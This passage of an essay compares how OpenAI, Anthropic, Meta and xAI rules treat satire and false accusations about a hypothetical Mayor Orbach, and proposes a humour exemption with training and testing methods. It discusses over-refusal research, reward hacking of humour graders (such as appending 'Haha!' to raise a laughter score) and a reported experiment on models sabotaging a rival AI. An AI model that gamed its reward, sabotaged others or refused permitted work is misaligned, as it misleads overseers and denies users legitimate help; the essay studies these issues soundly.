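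OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The rules discussed here come from the version OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025. Some details may have changed, because the company adjusted some defaults and dropped much of its advice on style.

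A written rule also doesn't show how a model behaves. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec is partly a target and that its models don't yet fully follow it.

### Requests that override the rule against abuse

Every rule in the 2025 Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule. OpenAI can vary a "system" rule for a particular product, but outside developers and users can't. Most of the other rules are defaults. A user can override a "user" rule by explicitly asking for something else, whereas context alone can override a "guideline". For example, asking a model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

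The rule against abuse has "user" authority. Models should avoid gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity toward individuals unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. "Roast Mayor Orbach" is an explicit instruction, since a roast consists of insults, but a model that answered "Write something funny about Mayor Orbach" with a page of abuse would break the rule. In OpenAI's example, a user complains about hating a coworker who types slowly. The model should sympathise, but mocking the coworker would break the rule.

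The Spec's roast example has a willing target, a user who is "a short and balding computer science professor" and asks to be roasted. The approved answer compares the professor's height to the inverse Ackermann function, which grows extremely slowly. OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. When OpenAI explained its ranking of rules in March 2026, its example was again a user who asks to be roasted.

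That choice of target avoids two difficulties, because the professor has agreed to the insults and supplied the material for them. Orbach has done neither, so the model must find something to mock and may make a false charge. The abuse rule covers roasts of other people, because it applies to "individuals" and doesn't require their consent. But the example doesn't help a model decide how far to go. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

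A firmer root rule forbids models from demeaning people for traits such as race, religion, gender or disability, and a user can't lift it by calling the result a roast. If someone asks for racist jokes, the model should decline without a lecture and offer other sharp jokes. An OpenAI model that followed these rules could have mocked Karin Keller-Sutter's budgets in rude language, but it would have left out the sexism that her staff objected to in Grok's roast.

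### Local law and political targets

OpenAI also tells its models to operate within applicable law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. This is a system-level rule, so a user can't waive it. In principle, it covers all of defamation law and the insult laws of Switzerland and Germany, so a vulgar roast could be acceptable for a user in Chicago but not for one in Bern.

The rule is hard to apply because the Spec doesn't explain what any of these laws require of a joke. Two Texas courts disagreed about the same satirical article, even though they had evidence and arguments that a chatbot never gets. OpenAI usefully guards against quiet censorship by requiring the model to tell the user what type of information it left out, and why, when local law requires it to omit something the Spec would otherwise allow. For example, a user in Turkey would at least learn that jokes about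 the president had been left out.

OpenAI's rule on political content concerns the audience more than the person being written about. Models must not write material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but they may write political content for a broad audience, even about a specific politician. A satirical column about Orbach's fountains is therefore allowed. OpenAI's example of a forbidden request is one for a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the current mayor.

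This rule wouldn't prohibit the mock news story in which Orbach takes 40,000 euros from a builder, as long as the user meant it for the town in general, but it would prohibit a version aimed at frightened pensioners, even if everything in that version were true.

### One satirical example and no mention of defamation

The 2025 Spec mentions satire once, under the rule against lying, and doesn't contain the words "parody" or "defamation". In the example, a user writing a satirical news article about the economy asks for made-up government statistics. In the approved answer, the Ministry of Finance reports that unemployment fell to 2.3% and inflation dropped by 50%. OpenAI comments that "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

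This resembles the courts' test of what a reasonable reader would believe, except that it considers only the user. An unemployment rate of 2.3% isn't absurd, and someone who saw the finished article might well believe it. The example is harmless mainly because it accuses nobody. OpenAI's explanation would also apply to the builder story, since the user who requested it doesn't expect it to be true either.

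Other passages come closer to protecting Orbach but don't quite cover her case. Under the rule against lying, models should not mislead third parties, which seems to include residents who might read the builder story. But this is another user-level rule, so an explicit request can override it. In a comment on a chatbot that hides which model it runs on, OpenAI says that models should follow developers' requests without trying to police the truth. It also says that people who use the output to mislead others may break its usage policies.

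The Spec's introduction also lists the risk that a model shares inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. That describes the danger of the builder story well, but OpenAI classes the risk as an "execution error", meaning that the model understood the task but made a mistake in carrying it out. This category fits the false claims ChatGPT made about Mark Walters when summarizing a lawsuit, but not a falsehood that the user asked for.

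The strongest ground for refusing may be the root rule against helping with illicit behaviour. A model has good reason to decline if a user wants the builder story "so that people think she's a criminal" and lives in a country where defamation is a crime. Without such a sign of bad intent, the model should assume good intentions. The Spec even forbids it to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse.

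A model can still ask where a story will appear if the answer would help it write a better one. The rule against questioning intent has a sensible purpose, because most people who want a political joke would resent being questioned about it, but it also leaves the model with little information about how it is most likely to cause harm.

### Judgement in Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that they generally prefer cultivating good judgement in Claude, Anthropic's model, to setting strict rules. They accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but warn that rules can lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw. They reserve firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be very serious or where people could exploit the lack of a fixed commitment. These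 "hard constraints" cover matters such as weapons of mass destruction but not defamation, so Claude has to weigh the harm of a false accusation against other considerations.

OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. One fairly common example is a joke that accuses a mayor of bribery.

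Under the constitution, Claude acts on behalf of its "principals", who include the businesses that build on it and the people who use it. It should also give weight to the interests of people who can't instruct it. Orbach can't tell Claude to drop the joke, but Claude should still weigh the damage to her reputation.

The user's interest also matters. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's perspective, and they treat the risk of excessive caution as just as real as the risk of harm. Refusing to write the bridge story therefore needs a justification, and there is no obvious one.

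In the constitution's more specific advice, Anthropic warns Claude against defamatory claims about real people and highly discriminatory jokes, but also criticises refusals to engage with clear hypotheticals and fiction. Both apply to the builder story, which is fiction that contains a believable false charge, so Claude can't decide by genre alone. Anthropic asks it to weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that someone is using creativity as a shield.

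According to Orbach, the details of a request often show better than the user's description of it whether the comedy or fiction is a shield for an accusation. A request for a short story about a bribed mayor gives a writer plenty of freedom. If the user insists on the mayor's real name, a real builder and the layout of the local newspaper, those details make the charge much more believable while adding little to the comedy.

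Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does uninstructed than for what a user requests. If a user asks for a joke about Orbach's long speeches and Claude adds an accusation of bribery, Claude is more responsible for the accusation than if the user had requested it. The same standard would count against an offer like Grok's to make the Keller-Sutter roast more extreme. OpenAI's example of the slow typist reflects a similar view, since the mockery would be acceptable if the user had asked for a roast.

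### Why an honest joke can still do harm

Anthropic's honesty rule applies to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both Claude and the user know are not Claude's own claims. If a user asks for the builder story, Claude isn't lying when it writes that prosecutors have charged the mayor. The bridge story and the builder story are equally honest by this standard.

The harm rule separates them because it also covers people outside the conversation. The residents who later read the builder story never agreed to treat it as a performance. Some may believe it, and Orbach is harmed if they do, even though the exchange that produced it was honest. A model that checked only whether it was lying would write any accusation for a user who asked for fiction.

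The honesty rule is still useful for charges that the model invents. In the satirical article about Orbach's fountains, the user knew that the fountains were made up but believed that she had really pleaded guilty to insurance fraud. Only the model could have known that the plea was invented, so it wasn't a performative assertion. If the model recognised that the plea was false, it misled the user, and the comic setting doesn't excuse that. If it produced the plea by mistake, as language models often do, it made a factual error but didn't lie. OpenAI's accuracy rule has much the same exception for creative work, which covers only cases where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth.

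Anthropic considers harm that Claude causes directly to be generally worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to cause with its help. By that standard, a model that writes the builder story is less responsible for the harm than the user who posts it, but it is still partly responsible. The risk is also easy to foresee when the user asks for something that looks like a news report.

A model can often satisfy both rules by making the joke absurd. If prosecutors charge Orbach with taking 40,000 fountains from a builder instead of euros, the user still gets a corruption story, and residents are unlikely to repeat it as news. A user who wants satire may prefer this version. If a user rejects every absurd version and insists on euros, that is a reason to suspect they want the story to be believed.

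### A stricter line in Claude's prompts

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts it uses in its own Claude apps. In the prompts for its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, Anthropic told Claude that it could write creative content about fictional characters but should avoid such content about "real, named public figures". It also told Claude to avoid persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures.

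The line about quotations addresses a real danger, because an invented quote is easy to copy and looks like evidence of what someone believes. But the line covers only persuasive writing, so it needn't rule out an obviously comic quote, such as Orbach declaring war on a pothole.

The line about creative content, read literally, is much broader. It discourages the roast of Orbach and the bridge story as well as the builder story, and it makes no exception for the political satire that courts protect most strongly. That is hard to reconcile with the constitution's view that refusals have real downsides, although the constitution came later. The word "avoids" does leave Claude some discretion.

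These prompts apply to Anthropic's apps, not to products that other companies build on Claude. A comedy website could write its own prompt and invite jokes about politicians. This makes some sense, because a satire site gives readers a clue that they're reading a joke, and a general chatbot doesn't. But it means that two people who send the same request to the same model may get different answers without knowing why.

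### Meta's disclaimer rule

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages about what its chatbots could say. According to Reuters, the chatbots could write false content about real people if they explicitly acknowledged that it was untrue. The document's example was an article alleging that a living member of the British royal family had chlamydia.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Most of the public anger concerned other passages, which allowed romantic conversations with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had removed those passages, which he called erroneous, and was revising the document. Meta had no comment on the royal example.

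As reported, the rule is broader than a humour exemption, which would let a model write as comedy what it would refuse to write as a sincere statement. The article about the royal needed only a disclaimer and didn't have to be funny, exaggerated or critical of anything. The model is honest with the user, who learns from the disclaimer that the story is false, but the disclaimer is easily lost when someone copies the text.

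The rule also works poorly for good satire. Stating that Orbach did not sell a bridge to a troll informs nobody and ruins the joke. A disclaimer is also far from enough to fix the builder story. The rule requires the same sentence in both cases, regardless of how believable each story is.

### What xAI tells Grok

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In early July, a published prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line within days, after Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. Turkish and Polish officials complained about Grok's insults in the same week.

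Requiring claims to be "well substantiated" makes sense for factual charges. A model that followed this rule wouldn't sincerely state that Orbach took a bribe. But the rule doesn't apply to insults, because no evidence could substantiate the claim that a prime minister is a pig. The line therefore encouraged Grok to offend people and limited only offensive claims that could be true or false.

xAI later blamed the July posts on a separate code change that was active for sixteen hours and gave Grok other instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Published prompts are thus an incomplete guide to what Grok receives. They also show nothing about its training, which may have a larger effect on how it answers.

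In a prompt published in late 2025, xAI told Grok that it had no restrictions on offensive content unless other instructions imposed them, and that it should not give overly realistic or specific help with crime in role-play or hypotheticals. One would expect such a prompt to produce posts like the roast of Keller-Sutter the following March, though nobody has shown which instructions Grok was following when it wrote that post. The main difference from OpenAI's rules is that the prompt sets no firm limit on sexist insults.

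### Rules for the people who ask

Developers also publish usage policies, which are rules for users and can be stricter than the rules for models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", although the company's instructions to its models do not use the word "defamation". Anthropic's policy prohibits creating and spreading deceptive or misleading information about a person.

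The contrast is sharpest at Meta. Its acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, forbids users to generate defamatory content. The internal standards reported by Reuters let Meta's own chatbots write false articles, with a disclaimer, about real people. The two rules are consistent if a false statement with a disclaimer isn't defamatory, but a user who read only the Llama policy probably wouldn't expect Meta to allow the chlamydia article.

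There is a good argument for putting defamation in the rules for users. OpenAI notes in the Spec that some violations are hard to address through model behaviour because they depend on how people later use the content. Only the user who requests the builder story knows whether it is for a comedy night or the residents' group. OpenAI can suspend the account of a user who breaks the policy.

For Orbach, however, a suspension comes after the damage. OpenAI may never see the post, especially if the user copies the text to another service, and the next user can request a similar story. A usage policy works best against someone who repeatedly makes false accusations from the same account, and offers much less protection against a single convincing story.

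### Three requests under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to three of the six requests about Orbach. "No answer" means the published or reported text doesn't settle the request.

| Rules | (1) "Roast Mayor Orbach" | (3) The builder story | (5) "Suppose she were a thief. How would she hide it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Yes, but no insults based on protected traits | No answer. The honesty rule permits it, but the rule on applicable law may not | Yes in general terms, but no detailed steps for committing a crime. No answer on using her name |
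| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | No direct answer, though a refusal needs a reason | No fixed answer. It isn't a lie, but the warning about defamation counts against it | Yes, if the hypothetical is clear and the details do no harm |
| Claude's app prompts, May 2025 | Avoid, if read literally | Avoid, if read literally | No answer, unless the user wants a story |
| Meta's internal standards, as reported in August 2025 | No answer | Yes, with a statement that it is untrue | No answer |
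| Grok's prompt, late 2025 | Yes | No answer | Yes, without overly realistic or specific help |
| OpenAI's usage policies, October 2025 | Yes, unless the user is harassing her | No, if the result is defamatory | No answer |

Most of the entries would stay the same if the target were a private person, such as Orbach's neighbour, the baker. Defamation law gives private people more protection than politicians, but most of these rules don't make that distinction for false accusations. OpenAI's privacy rule does separate public figures from other people, but it concerns true information. Claude's 2025 prompt mentions public figures only to restrict creative writing about them, so read literally, it would discourage a roast of the mayor but not one of the baker.

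## Writing a humour exemption and training a model on it

Most published rules don't settle whether a model may write the builder story about Mayor Orbach, but a humour exemption could. The exemption below is a proposal that no developer is known to use. It depends on the text the model would produce, whatever genre the user names, because the builder story and the bridge story are both mock news.

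### Six questions

Before writing, the model would ask:

1. Is the target a real and identifiable person, and if so, a public figure or a private individual?
2. Does the text make a factual charge, openly or through a hint?
3. Is the charge on the public record? A conviction, an official finding or an admission counts, but a rumour doesn't.
4. Would the text still read as a joke if someone copied it without the request?
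5. Does the joke rest on a protected trait, such as race or disability, or on sexual humiliation?
6. Did the user request the charge, or did the model add it?

A story about an invented mayor needs no exemption because the mayor has no reputation to lose, but a thinly disguised real mayor doesn't count as invented. *SafePyramid*'s defamation scenarios include satire about fictional politicians that parallels real controversies. For example, a story about "Mayor Norbach", whose town has the same pothole on Mill Street as Orbach's, is still about Orbach.

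If the text makes no factual accusation, the model can move on to the question about protected traits. If it does, the model should search for the record rather than rely on memory. If Orbach were on trial, the model could joke about the trial as long as the jokes didn't assume a verdict.

Even people are partly guessing when they judge whether a copied text still reads as a joke. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of how far human raters agree about humour. In one, ten annotators labelled headlines as satirical or real and were right 87.4% of the time. In another, six annotators sorted single sentences from satirical and regular news, and their agreement was only 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model should therefore check the most quotable sentence of a story as well as its headline.

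How much the user loses depends on the answer to the last question. If the model added the line about the bribe to a roast without being asked, it can delete the line and the user still gets the roast. If the user asked for that line, the model needs to offer something in its place.

### Five responses

| Response | When it fits | What the user might get |
|---|---|---|
| Write it | The text makes no factual charge, or nobody could believe the charge | Orbach sells the bridge to a troll |
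| Exaggerate the charge until nobody could believe it | The user wants a joke about corruption and the requested version is believable | A builder bribes Orbach with the moon, and she rezones it for parking |
| Keep to documented conduct | The record contains something worth mocking | A hymn to the fountains in the town's actual accounts |
| Use an invented person | The user wants a realistic story about corruption | The mayor of a made-up town takes the 40,000 euros |
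| Decline | The user insists on a believable false charge against Orbach, or on sexual humiliation | A short explanation and an offer of one of the other versions |

The exaggeration has to be in the accusation itself. People who retell a joke about a donkey delivering a bribe can leave out the donkey and keep the bribe, but the moon is harder to leave out when it is the bribe.

Political satire usually needs its real target, so an invented person is less useful to a satirist than to a novelist. That is a reason for the model to first offer a plainly absurd claim about the real person, such as one involving the moon. If the user has a documented scandal in mind, the model can ask for the source and work from that.

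The model doesn't need to refuse a roast that contains one sexist line among twenty harmless ones either. It can leave out that line and say so.

### How believable is too believable?

A simple calculation helps to decide when a charge needs exaggerating. Let V be the value of the piece, p the chance that readers believe the charge, and H the harm if they do. The model writes the piece if

V > p × H

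Suppose V is 1 and H is 50, invented numbers of which only the ratio matters. The threshold is p = 1/50, or 2%. If the chance that anyone believes the troll story is 0.1%, its expected harm is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, well below 1, so the model writes it. If the chance that anyone believes the builder story is 10%, its expected harm is 0.10 × 50 = 5, so the model looks for another version. The estimate of p should cover strangers who see copies of the text, not only the user.

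No model can estimate p to the nearest percentage point, but these two verdicts don't depend on that precision. With the same V and the same chances of belief, the troll is allowed and the builder is blocked for any H between 10 and 1,000.

Published satire is a harder test. By a rough estimate from the Ohio State survey, 3% of people sincerely believed the average satirical claim. With H at 50, that gives an expected harm of 1.5, so the rule would block the average joke from professional satirists. But H should vary with the claim, because believing that a politician pretended not to speak English does her less damage than believing that she took a bribe. If H is 20 for the joke about her English, the same 3% gives an expected harm of 0.6, and the rule would allow it.

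Words may work better than numbers here. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a coarse scale of this kind to grade unsafe answers by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. They rated a moderate harm as low if it probably wouldn't happen, and as moderate if it had a real chance of happening. A model could sort charges against Orbach in the same way.

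The calculation is also morally weak because the user gets V while Orbach bears p × H. People may take a 2% risk for their own amusement, but this user is risking somebody else's reputation. Popular jokes make the problem worse. If the builder story amused enough people to raise V to 10, it would pass the test, though Orbach would be no better off.

One reply is that Orbach accepted some of this risk when she took office, which is close to the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning about public figures. She also benefits, like everyone else in town, from living where people can mock a mayor. This reply has some force in her case, but it doesn't apply to her neighbour the baker, who sought no power.

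It seems better to limit how much harm V can justify. The model would refuse any believable false charge against a private individual, however funny. For an official, V would stay at 1 no matter how many people might laugh. A developer could also count harm to the target double because the target never agreed to it. That would lower the threshold from 2% to 1%, but the troll story would still pass.

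### Pairs that differ in one feature

A developer could put this rule in a system prompt, but training teaches it more thoroughly. The simplest training material is a set of requests with good answers. But if every acceptable example mentions a troll and every unacceptable one mentions a prosecutor, the model may learn only to avoid prosecutors. Pairs of examples that differ in only one feature make that mistake less likely.

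One way to make such pairs is to edit the joke out of satirical headlines. This is much easier than writing good satire, and The Onion prints fewer than 3% of the headlines its writers propose. In 2019 West and Horvitz ran an online game in which players changed Onion headlines as little as possible to make them pass for real news. For example, deleting "Delicious" from "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species" makes it read like a real headline.

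Five years later, Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting Serious about Humor*, had language models play the same game, which they call "unfunning". Student raters took 49% of GPT-4's edited headlines for real news, compared with 33% of the human players' edits and 4% of the Onion originals. GPT-4 was much worse at the reverse task of making serious headlines funny.

The edited headlines made better training data than unrelated news. Horvitz and colleagues trained a small language model to separate satire from serious headlines and tested it on headlines from the original game. It was right 80.3% of the time when its serious examples were the players' edits, 76.5% when they were GPT-4's edits, and 66.3% when they were unrelated news headlines. Unrelated news also differs from satire in subject and style, so a model trained on it can learn to detect those differences instead of humour.

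For the exemption, a developer would edit out the absurdity instead of the humour. The troll becomes a builder and the bridge becomes a paving contract, while the mayor, the layout and the comic tone stay the same. The correct response changes from writing the story to exaggerating it. Other pairs would keep the story fixed and change something else:

- A court record supplied with the request shows a conviction in one version and an acquittal in the other.
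- The target is the mayor in one version and the baker in the other.
- The user asks for a joke about bribery in one version and about long speeches in the other, and the draft answer mentions a bribe in both.

People would have to check the pairs, because about half of GPT-4's edits didn't convince the students. The finished dataset would also be a large collection of believable false accusations. A developer could limit the damage from a leak by inventing all the names and stating in each request that the person is real.

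Somebody could also misuse the method. Horvitz and colleagues found that GPT-4 often refused to write jokes on offensive topics but readily edited the offence out of existing ones. Anyone with enough pairs of original and edited jokes could train another model to put the offence back in.

### Famous names and passwords

A model trained on this exemption could wrongly learn to refuse any request that contains a famous name, or to write anything that a user calls satire. In either case, it would be relying on a feature that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it.

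How refusals spread to harmless requests is fairly well understood. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model can also learn to associate refusal with harmless parts of those requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these parts refusal triggers. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains "create a video" and "Can you help me", and a model trained to refuse it may later refuse innocent requests with the same phrases. The researchers didn't test names, but a model that had seen many refusals of false stories about presidents and film stars could easily come to treat the names as triggers.

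Their remedy resembles the paired examples. They removed the harmful part of each training request, kept the rest, and taught the model to answer what remained. For one version of Llama 3, 248 such examples worked better than about 22,000 general-purpose ones. The model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems after safety training with the general examples, but 1% after training with the matched ones. But on one test, the share of harmful requests that it didn't refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%.

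*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to an earlier stage, when models first learn from large amounts of text and form similar representations of harmful requests and requests that only look harmful. It reports that training a model to tell the two apart reduced needless refusals without making it less safe. For political jokes, the builder story and the bridge story would be a natural pair for a model to learn to tell apart.

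Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*, surveyed 45 professional stand-up performers, most of whom used language models to polish or review their scripts. Of those who used AI, 31.4% had met a safety refusal, usually just occasionally. The survey didn't establish how many of those refusals were mistakes.

A model would learn to comply with requests labelled "satire" if the word appeared in its training mainly beside requests that it should fulfil. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar weakness in OpenAI's o3, which received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. It answered the one that read like an engineering question and refused the blunter one. Users can easily reword a request, so a rule that depends on wording offers little protection.

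The training pairs should therefore include the builder story labelled "satire", for which the right response is the moon, and the unlabelled bridge story, which the model should simply write. They should also include harmless jokes about very famous people. A user's explanation can still matter when it contains something the model can use, such as a link to a court record.

### Scoring the answers

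After learning from examples, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A joke has no correct answer to compare it with, as a maths problem does, so the grader uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes checking a single right answer as the special case of a rubric with one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, explains how rubrics make reinforcement learning possible for tasks where nobody can check the answer directly.

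How a rubric combines its criteria matters a great deal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that adds the weights of the good features an answer has and the bad features it avoids, then divides the sum by the total of all the weights. Suppose a rubric for jokes about Orbach gives 3 points for being funny, 2 for being about her, 3 for still reading as a joke when copied, and 4 for avoiding a believable false charge, for a total of 12.

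The moon story earns all 12 points and scores 1. The builder story is funny and about Orbach, so it earns 5 points and scores 0.42. A plain refusal earns only the 4 points for avoiding the charge and scores 0.33. If the model produced only the builder story and the refusal, training would push it towards the builder story.

OpenAI's safe-completion method avoids this by multiplying. Yuan and colleagues give each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

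r = h × s

If the builder story gets a safety score of 0, its reward is 0 however funny it is. The moon story might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.9. A refusal that offers the moon story might get 0.4, because the method also gives credit for useful alternatives. Multiplying the scores also protects Orbach from the problem with V, because amusement can't offset a definite violation.

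### What happens when funniness earns the reward

A helpfulness score for jokes has to include some measure of funniness, and there is evidence that such measures favour harmful jokes. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,000 joke openings from Reddit. The openings were harmless, but they came from jokes that a classifier had marked as stereotypical, so a model could end them with or without a stereotype. Six open models each wrote five endings per opening in response to a plain request, and five more in the style of each of 50 famous comedians. Automated raters scored the resulting 15 million or so jokes for funniness, stereotypes and toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful content.

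A language model rater classified 58% of the jokes from the plain request as stereotypical and 35% as toxic. With the comedian styles, the figures were 59% and 39%. Stereotypical or toxic jokes received average humour scores 10–21% higher than the others. The model rated 81% of the strongly stereotypical jokes "hilarious", compared with 69% of those without stereotypes.

Asking the models to avoid offence helped only a little. Telling OLMo-2 13B to complete the joke "without being offensive" reduced its share of stereotypical jokes from 61% to 52% and its share of toxic jokes from 48% to 46%.

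The exact percentages are not very reliable. A specialised classifier marked 71% of the jokes from plain requests as toxic, twice as many as the language model did. In a test on satirical headlines, the rater marked more than 80% of the original, serious headlines as toxic too. Human judgements of funniness give the finding some independent support. Among GPT-4's satirical headlines, 21% of those that people found funny contained stereotypes, compared with 9% of those they didn't. The human results for toxicity were mixed.

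Dogra and colleagues didn't train any model on the humour scores, and they didn't count false accusations. Their results still suggest that training a model to favour the funniest endings, with no other criterion, would tend to select the more harmful ones. Jokes about bribery may have the same advantage with a grader, since they are familiar and have a clear target, but nobody appears to have measured that.

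But humour doesn't have to be harmful. When Cui and colleagues had five newer models continue existing jokes, raters found mild toxicity in 3–10% of the results and severe toxicity in under 1%. The prompts and raters differed from those of the earlier study, so improvements in the models may not explain the whole drop. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) reports that a system for writing funny captions scored near zero on a standard detector of abusive language. *HumorGen* (2026) describes training that encourages wordplay and absurdity over denigration, which is roughly what the exemption calls for in the moon story.

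Measures of funniness are also easy to fool. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, rewarded a model according to how likely another model was to respond with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply typically raised the predicted probability of laughter several hundred times. A different measure, meant to detect surprise, accepted 13 of 50 replies with randomly shuffled words and 12 of 50 witty ones. A filter for fluent language caught the shuffled replies, but the combined measure also rejected some of the witty ones, and Larson abandoned it.

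Larson planted these tricks to test the measures, and the trained model showed no sign of having discovered them. A developer who trains on jokes about real people should still expect a trick like these to work, and should have people read a sample of the highest-scoring answers. If many of them mention envelopes of cash, the model is being rewarded for the wrong thing.

### Teaching the reasons

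Developers can also train a model to reason from the written rule before it answers, a method called deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the steps. A capable reasoning model receives a request with the relevant policy, works through the policy in writing, and answers. The developer then trains a model on that reasoning and answer. In its version, OpenAI removes the policy text from the training request, so the model must learn to apply the rule without seeing it.

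The reasoning for the builder story would include that Orbach is a real mayor, that the story accuses her of a crime, that a search found no record of that crime, and that residents could mistake a copy of the story for news. It would also include that the user asked for a joke about corruption. The conclusion would be that the bribe should be changed to the moon.

OpenAI's safe-completion training builds on this method. Yuan and colleagues taught a model to answer directly, give a partial answer within the safety rules, or refuse and suggest something else. Exaggeration and invented people are the comic equivalents of the partial answer. In a comparison where only the safety training differed, raters judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for a model trained only to comply or refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's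 in 30%. The raters saw requests related to illegal behaviour, so the results may not carry over to jokes about real people.

Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour may matter as much as showing it examples. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports experiments with scenarios in which a model could misbehave, for instance by sabotaging a rival AI. Training on examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the answers to include the model's reasoning about its values, misbehaviour fell to 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well even though it was quite different from the test scenarios.

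Sabotage is very different from satire, but the result is a good reason to explain the exemption in training. A model that has learned only that trolls are acceptable may have no way to judge a request for a dragon. If it has learned that the residents never agreed to take part, it has a basis for judging the dragon, a fake interview or a forged invoice.

Developers can also apply a written rule without further training. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) has a reasoning model work out the most helpful answer, revise it for safety, and then check it against all the rules before replying. A comedy website could ask for the same sequence in its system prompt. This order suits humour because the model works out the joke before checking it for false accusations.

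### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

The exemption mixes fixed rules with judgement. "Never add a crime that the user didn't ask for" is a fixed rule, and a developer can easily check whether a model follows it. "Exaggerate until nobody could believe it" requires judging what strangers would believe, and sensible people may disagree about that.

Vague rules can produce inconsistent judgements even when no one disagrees about a joke. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that a model told to "minimize harm" may or may not count harm to reputation, and may switch between the two readings. They had a panel of models judge 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting the ambiguous rules made the judgements more consistent, and so did telling the models how to interpret them. In the humour exemption,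 "believe" most needs clarifying. It should refer to what a stranger who sees only the text would believe, because otherwise a model could reason that the user knows it's a joke and approve everything.

But a consistent rule can still be wrong, as a ban on all jokes about crime would be. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that judgement should in principle cope better with changing circumstances, and satire depends on circumstances more than most writing does. The story in which Orbach sells the bridge is safe today partly because towns don't sell their bridges. If the council put the bridge up for sale next year, a version with a human buyer would need to be reassessed.

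Courts handle this mixture with precedents. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, who learn what a general rule means from how earlier judges applied it and must then stay reasonably close to those decisions. A developer could attach a list of decided cases to the exemption, with the reasons for each decision. The troll and the moon would be listed as permitted and the donkey as not permitted. The model would then treat a new request like the cases it most resembled in the respects that the reasons mention.

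In this exemption, fixed rules suit believable false accusations against private individuals, sexual humiliation, and crimes the model would add unprompted, because refusing these does little harm. Jokes about officials leave more room for judgement, because wrongly refusing them suppresses political comedy and the model can nearly always write an exaggerated version instead.

Courts also have appeals, and He and colleagues note that AI training has nothing comparable. When a model misjudges a joke, the user can rephrase the request or complain, but Orbach may not know that the conversation took place. A developer could give her some say by letting the targets of jokes report bad outputs and adding the disputed ones to the list of decided cases.

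## Testing whether a model applies the exemption well

A developer who has trained a model on the humour exemption needs to know whether the model writes the bridge story about Mayor Orbach, exaggerates the builder story, and treats other mayors the same way. Counting refusals isn't enough to find out, because a model that refuses every request could get a perfect score on a test that looks only for false charges, as could a model that writes everything on a test that looks only for refusals of harmless jokes.

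### What to measure

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | The model writes the builder story as straight news | Ask for believable false charges and read the answers |
| Over-refusal | It declines the bridge story | Ask for harmless jokes about real people and count refusals |
| An invented charge in a permitted joke | A roast about long speeches mentions an envelope of cash | Read the jokes that the model was right to write |
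| Unequal treatment | It roasts Orbach but not a mayor from another party with the same record | Send the same request with different names |

Invented accusations are the easiest failure to miss. An over-refusal test would count almost any answer to "Roast Mayor Orbach" as a success, and a test made of harmful requests probably wouldn't include that request at all, so someone has to read the answers to catch them.

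### Two definitions of defamation

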